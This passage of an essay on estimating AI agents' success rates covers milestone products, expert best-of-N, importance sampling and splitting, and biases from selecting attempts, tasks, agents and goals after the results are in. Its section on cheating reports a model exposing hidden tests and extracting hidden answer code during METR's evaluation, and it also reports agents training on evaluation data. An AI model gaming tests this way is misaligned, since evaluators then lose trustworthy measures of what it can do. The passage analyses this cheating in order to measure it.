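Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, several adapted from the GAIA benchmark. The agents used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are both old models now. For each task, the researchers ran 100 full attempts and 100 attempts per milestone, starting later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts at earlier ones. For expert best-of-N, they did three runs per task with 16 candidates at every step.

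The full attempts were graded in two ways. Under idealized grading, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, which is what the milestone method assumes. Grading by outcome depended only on the final answer. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Full attempts, idealized | Milestone estimate | Full attempts, by outcome | Expert best-of-N |
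|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 58% | 55.6% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Puzzles in a series of folders | 46% | 39.2% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Debugging a script | 30% | 36.4% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Changing a program twice | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.8% |

Under idealized grading, the measured rate fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one of the ten tasks. Under grading by outcome, it fell outside on seven, and each time the estimate was too low. Two of those seven were outside by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 full attempts, but the gaps on the freon and folder tasks are far too large to be sampling error. On the folder task, 33 of the 100 attempts reached the right final answer without submitting every intermediate answer correctly in order. The milestone method counts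 such attempts as failures. Højmark and colleagues deliberately picked tasks with a strict sequence, so the method would probably miss more successes on a large program with several bugs that an agent can fix in any order.

Expert best-of-N underestimated the agent's success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little relation to the measured rates. The doubling task shows the flaw almost in isolation. The agent solved it 96% of the time, but the task has eight submissions, and eight first picks give an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%, the figure in the table. The estimates would have been even lower if the researchers had counted failed expert runs as zero instead of leaving them out of the averages.

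### When the product is too high

The milestone product can also overestimate p1, especially if the starting states come from people. An agent that completed the first milestone itself may have left messy code and a long, confusing record. Starting it from a clean reference solution instead makes the second milestone easier, and that solution can also reveal where the problem is.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, collect evidence of this from software benchmarks. On ChainSWE, which has 100 chains of related bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. On SWE-Milestone, agents scored around 80% or higher when they attempted each milestone separately, starting from a reference version, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Neither comparison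 directly tests the milestone product, because both report averages over stages rather than success on whole chains. Part of the drop on ChainSWE may also come from failed earlier repairs, which the product already accounts for.

Peng and colleagues propose that testers multiply the success rates of the stages before running the whole task, then report the logarithm of predicted over observed success. In their example, four repairs that each succeed 80% of the time give a predicted success rate of 41% for the whole task. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the predicted rate is about four times the observed one, a gap of 2.0 bits. They found no earlier study that carried out the full procedure.

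This check needs some successful full attempts, so testers can't use it on the tasks where they most need the milestone method. They could use it on easier tasks of the same kind to see whether the product tends to be too high or too low, and then treat the estimate for the hard task with corresponding caution.

Long tasks made of near-identical steps are a simpler case. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step from a random sample of steps, and finds that the error rate stays about the same as the puzzle gets larger. A small inaccuracy in such an estimate can still greatly change the predicted chance of a perfect run. Over 10,000 steps without correction, that chance is about 1 in 22,000 if the error rate per step is 0.10%, and about 1 in 60,000 if it is 0.11%.

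### The correct weight

Højmark and colleagues explain the failure of expert best-of-N with importance sampling. This is a standard way to estimate a rare event's probability by drawing from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then correcting for the change. If p(x) is the probability of a run x under the unaided agent and q(x) its probability with help, each successful run must count with the weight

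w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

If help makes a particular successful run 50 times as likely, that run is weighted as one fiftieth of a success. The average of these weights over all aided runs, with failures counting as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the unaided agent's success probability, as long as every successful run the unaided agent could produce is also possible with help.

Expert best-of-N uses 1/(i(i + 1)) in place of this weight. To see how far off that is, suppose a share h of all candidates at some step is useful, and that a useless step always leads to failure. Suppose also that the expert never misjudges a candidate and can read as many as necessary, in random order rather than sorted. The expert then makes every useful step 1/h times as likely as before, so the correct weight is h. The average of the method's factor is

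h/(1 − h) × (1 + h × ln(h)/(1 − h)).

| Useful candidates (the correct weight) | Average best-of-N factor |
|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% |
| 50% | 30.7% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.96% |

Under these assumptions, the weight given to human help is nearly right on average for hard steps and about half what it should be for easy ones. The ten easy steps cause the thousandfold error in the earlier example. The averages for hard steps aren't very reliable, because about half of the 0.96% comes from the one case in a hundred when the first candidate is useful. An evaluator who makes three runs will usually miss that case and get a much lower number.

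The expert could avoid the bias against easy steps by marking all the useful candidates instead of stopping at the first. The agent would then continue from a marked candidate chosen at random, and the factor for the step would be the share of candidates marked. If 15 of 16 candidates were useful at each of ten steps, the estimate would be (15/16)¹⁰ = 52%, compared with 0.1% from ten first picks. However, the expert would have to read 160 candidates, and the estimate would still be too low if the agent could have recovered from steps that the expert rejected.

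Written hints need another calculation. An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities could take a successful run, delete the hint from the record, and compute how likely the agent's actions would have been without it. Dividing this probability by the probability of the same actions with the hint gives the run's weight. In principle, averaging the weights over all hinted runs, with failed runs counted as zero, estimates the unaided success rate, provided the evaluator gives the hint by a fixed rule.

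The practical obstacle is that agent runs are long. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If each token is 1% less likely without the hint, 1,000 tokens reduce the weight by a factor of about 23,000. Another run's weight could easily differ by several orders of magnitude, and a few runs with large weights would then dominate the estimate.

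To keep the weights under control, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to make the rare event more common, while penalizing it for departing too far from the original. For events with a probability below one in ten million, they report that their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included in the comparison. Their most systematic tests used small models, outputs of at most 50 tokens, and events such as the appearance of a particular token.

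Even there, estimates for the rarest events from 128 samples were typically off by as much as a factor of 16, excluding the worst 5%. That is accurate enough to tell whether a failure happens once in a million or once in a billion runs. An agent attempt can contain thousands of times as many tokens, and these results don't show that the weights would stay manageable at that length.

### Splitting promising attempts

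Another family of methods, importance splitting, leaves the agent unchanged. Testers copy the partial attempts that have made progress and continue each copy separately. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) contrasts this with importance sampling, which changes the probabilities of the process.

One version, adaptive multilevel splitting, is closely related to the milestone method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how it sets a series of rising thresholds on a score and multiplies the probabilities of passing each threshold given the one before. It doesn't miss alternative routes, because the rare event is defined as a high score, and any result above the final threshold is also above the lower ones. Agent tasks seldom come with such a score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that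 deletes important data. It is clear afterwards whether the agent did so, but no natural score measures how close it came.

Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't require every success to follow the same route. Suppose testers start 100 attempts at a task, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause them all at a checkpoint. The four attempts that have found the faulty file have a total weight of 0.04, and the other 96 have a total weight of 0.96. The testers then continue with 50 copies from each group and divide each group's weight equally among its copies, so each copy weighs 0.0008 in the first group and 0.0192 in the second.

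If five copies in the first group succeed and none in the second, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.4%. The milestone method would have dropped the 96 attempts that hadn't found the file. This method keeps them, so if one of their copies succeeds by an unforeseen route, it adds 1.92 percentage points. Counting such successes makes the estimate right on average, but a single one raises it almost sixfold.

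Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied the method to unwanted content in short texts. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however testers group the partial texts, and that the grouping affects only its precision. In their experiments on an event that happened about once in 80,000 samples, the best grouping they list needed less than half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by a score for how far the partial text already showed the behaviour needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling. Random grouping needed over five times as many, and 91% of its estimates were zero.

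The best result came from using the model's internal activations early on, when the text contained few clues. Evaluators without access to a model's internals would need another signal of progress. They could group attempts by milestones or an expert's judgement, and a mistaken judgement would then make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. Grouping attempts seems a better use of experts' time than estimating the value of individual choices, though Liu and colleagues' experiments don't include agent tasks.

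Splitting an agent's attempt also requires saving and restoring the environment together with the agent's record. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software agents, does this after every turn. It stores only the changed parts of the disk and lets several continuations start from the same point without affecting one another. It restores files but not the computer's memory, so programs that were running have to start again. A live website or a conversation with a customer is harder to restore.

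Unlike expert best-of-N, importance sampling and splitting can in theory recover an unaided success rate, and they have worked on short texts. For long agent tasks, the milestone product is easier to use, but it is reliable only if the milestones are necessary and the starting states resemble those the agent reaches on its own.

### Reporting help without converting it

Some recent evaluations report human help alongside the success rate without converting it into an unaided probability. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, lets people take over from an agent and records how many times they intervene and for how many seconds. On one level of tasks in a code editor, takeovers raised the success rate of the model Qwen2.5-VL from 6.7% to 66.7%, a human contribution of 3.3 bits. This contribution is easy to calculate because *ProSoftArena* also measured the agent without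 help. When the agent had to ask for help itself, the gains were small because it rarely asked.

In ordinary work, there is usually no comparison run in which the agent works without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI researchers gave to agents. The agents might have succeeded without that help, since people may also step in to save time.

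Such records can still put limits on how many tasks an agent would have finished alone. Suppose it finishes 60 of 100 tasks, 35 of them with help. If help never turned a success into a failure, the agent would have finished between 25 and 60 of these tasks alone. A team could narrow this range by withholding help on a random sample of tasks and counting the successes.

The kind of help matters too. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. In 35.2% of cases, a person got the task moving again by adding context or clarifying the requirements, and in 34.7% by diagnosing the problem or changing the method. People edited part of the work in 3.2% of cases and took it over in 0.7%. An expert who only picks among the agent's own candidates does none of these things. If the original instructions left out a requirement that only the user knows,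 an unaided attempt partly measures how well the agent guesses, and the testers may want to add the requirement and run the task again.

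## Choosing attempts, tasks and agents after the results are known

Whoever reports an agent's results knows how each attempt ended, unlike an expert who picks the agent's next step during an attempt. On the invented task, a team could run the tested agent ten times and present a passing attempt as typical. Ten runs will include at least one pass 89.3% of the time, but a customer who runs the agent once succeeds only 20% of the time.

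The team could instead have the scaffold check each result itself and submit the first one that passes. If the check is always right, the customer also gets the 89.3%. The choice then counts towards p1, because the scaffold makes it with information that is available whenever someone uses the agent. If the reporter makes the choice using the grader's verdicts, its effect disappears when the customer runs the agent. Reporters can choose attempts, tasks, agents and goals this way.

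### A choice the user could make too

Attempts at open-ended work differ in quality, so it can be worth running several and keeping the best. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much this improves the result. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. Each agent could test its versions on an evaluation set of flights from 2006, and the researchers scored the program it delivered on a million other flights from that year. The score was the AUC, the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

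The researchers built six agents from three scaffolds and two models, and ran each 52 times under the same settings. They calculated what a user would get by making several attempts, rejecting any that broke the task's data rules, and keeping the one with the best evaluation score.

| Attempts | Median AUC on unseen flights | Gain over the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.0264 |
| Best of 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0345 |
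| Best of 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0400 |

The best of three attempts scores 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, and the best of ten scores 0.0136 higher. The medians would have been the same if the researchers had chosen attempts by their scores on the unseen flights, which no user could do, so the gain from choosing is part of the system's contribution.

The benefit may be smaller in later use. On flights from 2007, the delivered programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also acknowledge that they chose this selection rule after scoring the runs. However, such a simple rule leaves little room for tuning.

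Choosing attempts by score alone would have been risky, because ten of the 312 broke the data rules and those ten include the seven highest scores. Five had trained on the evaluation set, and five had computed features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring. Excluding all ten lowers the best score in the study from 0.8293 to 0.7695, so the reported best score would have depended on whether anyone had checked the code. The median for the best of three hardly changes.

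### Attempts in which the agent cheats

METR (2026) had to decide how to treat such attempts in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some attempts, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

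The estimated 50% time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts. The table shows METR's three results next to a hypothetical version of the running example, in which 30 of the tested agent's 160 failures are attempts that passed the tests by cheating.

| Cheating attempts count as | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) | Success rate on the invented task | Contribution in bits |
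|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 40 of 200, or 20% | 3.32 |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 40 of 170, or 23.5% | 3.56 |
| Successes | over 270 hours | 70 of 200, or 35% | 4.13 |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which estimates how often the agent solves the task legitimately given its current tendency to cheat. Counting cheating as success estimates how often the agent passes the grader. Neither method gives the success rate the agent would have if it couldn't cheat. On the invented task, that rate would be 20% if all 30 cheating attempts would have failed without cheating, and 35% if all would have succeeded.

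Discarding the attempts assumes that the agent would have solved 23.5% of them honestly, the same share as of the rest. If it cheats mostly when stuck, that share is too high. Discarding also left METR with no data on several long tasks that were important for the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR doesn't regard any of the three horizons as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art.

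All three counts also depend on noticing the cheating. An undetected cheat is a success in every row.

### Tasks removed after the test

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks. Reviewers read the 80 failures, find that 20 of the failed tasks are impossible, and remove them. The agent's score rises from 20% to 25% (20 of 80).

This correction is fair if the reviewers apply it to both the tested agent and the reference. The reference can't solve the impossible tasks either, so the correction also raises its average by a quarter. The difficulty and the shortfall, which are calculated from these averages, each fall by 0.32 bits, so the contribution stays the same. If the reviewers update only the tested agent's score, the agent's contribution rises by 0.32 bits even though it solved no more tasks.

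But reviewers who read only failures find only the errors that lowered the agent's score. If five of its 20 successes came from faulty tests that accept wrong results, reviewers should remove those tasks too, which leaves 15 successes in 75 tasks, or 20% again. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this limitation because it examined tasks that models often failed. That was a good way to find defects, but correcting the score would also require auditing the tasks that models usually pass.

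Corrections of this kind are common in difficult benchmarks. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed 12. All the scores rose, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. The old and new percentages therefore shouldn't appear on one chart as if the increase showed progress.

On a benchmark of unsolved problems, nobody knows which tasks are possible. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes one such benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 mathematics problems. Its makers estimate that 10% to 40% of them can't be solved in the required form. A model that solved ten of the 50 would score 20%, but by that estimate it would have solved between 22% and 33% of the solvable problems. Two problems were removed from the benchmark in July 2026 because the programs that checked answers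 weren't reliable enough at recognising correct ones. That is a legitimate reason for removal, since it applies to every model and doesn't depend on which models had solved the problems.

### The best of twenty agents

Suppose a team builds twenty versions of an agent and tests each once on the same 100 tasks. Every version has a true success rate of 50% on every task, and the results are independent. The standard deviation of each score is five percentage points, so some versions will score above 50% and some below. The team reports the highest score.

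Let F(k) be the probability that one version solves at most k of the 100 tasks. All twenty solve at most k with probability F(k)²⁰, so the best score is exactly k with probability F(k)²⁰ − F(k − 1)²⁰. The expected best score is therefore

Σ k × (F(k)²⁰ − F(k − 1)²⁰), summed over k = 0 to 100,

which is 59.3. There is also a 44% chance that the best version scores 60 or more, although any one version does so less than 3% of the time. When the team runs the winner again, its expected score is 50. Compared with a reference that also has a true rate of 50%, the winner would appear to contribute a quarter of a bit.

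*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) uses this formula to make comparisons with random guessing fairer. Researchers often compare the best of many prompts with the expected score of one random guesser. The paper compares the best of t prompts with the best of t guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers is expected to get 57.5% right. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that expected score.

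In one study, six small language models each answered 16 sets of questions, using prompts with one, two or four worked examples. Up to 200 prompts were tried for each of the 288 combinations of model, question set and number of examples. The best prompt beat the expected score of a single random guesser in 255 combinations. In 56 of those (22%), it didn't beat the expected best score from as many random guessers as there were prompts. This second baseline was also better at predicting whether the chosen prompt would beat chance on questions that weren't used to choose it.

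The 59.3% is close to a worst case for twenty equal agents at a 50% success rate, because scores vary less when tasks differ in difficulty. If variation between attempts at the same task made up a quarter of the total variance, roughly the share for Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation would be 2.5 points instead of five, and the expected score of the best of twenty equal agents would be about 55%.

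The versions may also differ in ability, so some of the winner's lead may be real. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of five points, the same as the noise in the scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. A team that picks the best of twenty versions will then probably get an above-average agent, but the agent's winning score will still be higher than its true success rate.

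### Goals chosen after the result

The 5.64 bits of difficulty on the invented task assume that the testers named the goal before the attempt. Now suppose the reference agent works in an environment with fifty possible achievements, each of which it reaches with probability 2%, independently of the others. Afterwards, someone looks at what happened and announces an achievement. The chance that there is at least one to announce is

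1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6%,

so the difficulty of reaching some goal on the list is only 0.65 bits. If the announcement gives the 5.64 bits of the particular goal, it makes a result that chance produces about two times in three look like one that it produces once in fifty. The same calculation applies if fifty teams each try one 2% goal and only the successful ones publish.

The goals may not be independent. If all fifty always occur together, the chance of reaching at least one is still 2% and the difficulty is still 5.64 bits. If no two can occur in the same attempt, the chances add up to 100% and the difficulty is zero. A cautious analyst who doesn't know how the goals overlap can subtract log₂(50) from the difficulty of the announced goal, which gives zero bits here.

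Widening the goal also limits how much a good agent can contribute. An agent that reaches each of the fifty goals 20% of the time will almost certainly reach at least one. But the reference reaches at least one 63.6% of the time, so the agent contributes only 0.65 bits to that result, compared with 3.32 bits for any goal named in advance.

In practice, nobody lists the goals that a reporter would have been equally happy to announce, so the length of that list is a matter of judgement. A loosely stated goal also requires judgement. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test by Tsoukalas and colleagues on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An agent tried to prove or disprove 353 formal statements and settled nine, which belonged to seven problems. It unambiguously resolved only four of these problems. In another, the answer depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the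 claim under one reading and proved it under a second, while a third reading remains open. A reporter could therefore announce nine settled statements or four solved problems, depending on what counts as the goal.

### How many problems did they try?

Most announcements about AI systems solving open problems now come from mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They built their benchmark to count failed attempts as well as successes. Before any model had attempted it, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems listed on his website, which catalogues Erdős's problems. He looked for problems that seemed difficult and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, in one attempt with a limit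 of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. The researchers made further attempts with Astra, using varying scaffolds and larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
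|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed all 172 completed attempts at the other 63 conjectures, most of which had between two and five attempts each. It solved two conjectures every time, so the 3% doesn't mean that it had a 3% chance on each one.

The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost $1,586 in total. A company could truthfully report that its model had solved five important open problems with less than $1,600 of computing, without mentioning that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The benchmark run alone cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per problem solved.

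In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, obtained with an internal version of Astra. It called the ten "a selection", according to a repost by Human Progress. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's statement that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, and noted that there was no information about money spent on problems the model failed to solve. Without that information, on either reading, the figure can't be used to estimate what the next solution would cost.

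The published proofs are still valid. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's significant results in mathematics as an existence proof, meaning that they show such contributions are possible. One correct proof is enough to show this, however many attempts failed, but estimating how often the system succeeds requires counting the failures too.

### Claims that do give a denominator

Some other claims from 2026 include the number of problems a system tried, but the resulting fraction is rarely a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, discusses a study that used AI to screen 700 Erdős problems labelled as open. The study counted 13 as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with existing solutions it found in the literature. The survey points out that 13 out of 700 therefore mixes solving with searching. The number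 of problems that were really open is also unknown, since at least eight of the 700 were not.

The First Proof project avoids this by using research problems that its organisers have solved but not published. In the first round, in February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported attempts at all ten problems. The company first counted five proofs as likely correct, then six (The Sociable, *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*), then five again (eWeek, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*). With the number of problems fixed at ten, the success rate still depended on how closely experts had read the proofs. In the organisers' own test, publicly available models produced confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct.

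In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. A mathematician who could use all four systems and recognise a correct proof would therefore have a success rate of 70%. The success rate of the best single system can be no higher than this.

The largest denominator comes from OpenAI's release of October 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, in 722 manuscripts that form 372 groups of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this isn't the model's success rate either, because it excludes correct solutions that OpenAI thought unimportant and includes partial progress and proofs that nobody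 has independently checked. Still, reporting the number of attempted problems makes this release much more informative than the ten selected results from August.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many in OpenAI's release. The page separates solutions from the benchmark run, from Epoch's other attempts and from outsiders. Only solutions from the benchmark run, such as Astra's two, count towards a model's score. Epoch's other attempts don't count because they didn't follow the benchmark's protocol, and the page lists outside solutions mainly for context.

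Published solutions may end up in the training data of future models. Epoch AI's answer is to remove problems that were solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This prevents a new model from scoring by memory, but it biases the comparison against older models. Any problem an older model solved before that date is removed, so the older model's score on the rest would be zero. If Astra's two problems were removed, for example, a new model that solved one of the others would look better than Astra, even if it could never have solved those two without having seen the answers. Running Astra again wouldn't fully remove the bias, because the remaining set would still lack the problems Astra is best at. A fairer comparison would give both models new problems.

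### Reporting rules and their limits

The most useful precaution is to fix the goals, tasks, number of attempts, budget and treatment of cheating before the first attempt. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster way to train agents, follows a small rule of this kind when it compares methods at a fixed training budget. It scores the latest version of each model saved within the budget. Choosing the version with the best score would have repeated the problem of the twenty agents.

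A spending limit set in advance can settle which solutions count even if costs were miscalculated during the run. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran their benchmark, OpenAI hadn't announced Astra's prices, so their software used those of an older model. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high, and each failed attempt had cost $545 to $572 instead of $300. The researchers recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that had stayed within the $300 limit. This lowered the score from three solved conjectures to two by excluding a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405, which they reported separately. The correction wasn't perfect, because the agent had seen the wrong budget while it worked and might have paced itself differently otherwise.

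Unplanned analyses can still be valuable if a paper labels them as unplanned. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka list which of their results come from planned comparisons and which they added after seeing the data. Readers can then treat the added results as ideas to test.

A log of every attempt lets readers apply their own rules, as METR did when it published three horizons. The log should include abandoned attempts and the reason for every exclusion. But outsiders can't easily verify that a log is complete. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI published the number of problems its model had attempted but not the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating the claim that single agents solved problems from single prompts as unverified until others could use the model and replicate the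 results. Even complete logs from every company would omit some attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that hobbyists and mathematicians can try these problems too.

Most testers allow themselves to repeat an attempt if the infrastructure failed, for example because a server crashed. They should decide this without looking at the result, since people look harder for technical excuses after a failure. Even then, the rule can introduce a bias if failed attempts last longer than successful ones. Suppose that a crash occurs with probability 1% in each hour, that successful attempts take ten hours, and that failing attempts run to a 72-hour limit. About 90% of the would-be successes finish, but only 48% of the would-be failures do. If the true success rate is 20%, the rate among finished attempts is

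(0.20 × 0.904)/(0.20 × 0.904 + 0.80 × 0.485) = 31.8%.

Restarting every crashed attempt until it finishes gives the same 31.8%, because long attempts that would have failed keep crashing, while short successful ones finish. Testers can avoid this bias by saving each attempt's state and resuming from it after a crash. If they can't, they should report how many attempts crashed and how long each had run.

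The remedy for a winner's inflated score is to run the chosen agent again and report only the new result. For the best of twenty equal agents, the expected score falls from 59.3% to 50%. If the agent has an independent 50% chance of success on each of the 100 tasks, one fresh run has a standard error of five points, and averaging four runs reduces it to 2.5. Fresh runs on the same tasks remove the luck of the first run, but they don't show whether the team has tuned the agent to those tasks. New tasks are better, ideally ones that resemble later use, since the flight programs lost two thirds of their gain when the data came from another year. The team must also accept the new score, because testing the runner-up after a disappointing result starts the selection again.

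If fresh runs are too expensive, testers can select the reference the same way as the new agent. A team that reports the best of twenty versions on the 100 tasks should compare it with the best of twenty versions of the reference. If all forty versions have a true rate of 50%, both winners are expected to score 59.3%, and the apparent contribution of a quarter of a bit disappears on average. If the reference is random guessing, Yauney and Mimno's formula gives the baseline without any runs. If it is a real agent, the team has to build and test the extra versions with as much effort as it puts into its own. Otherwise, part of the measured contribution comes from the extra work on the new agent.
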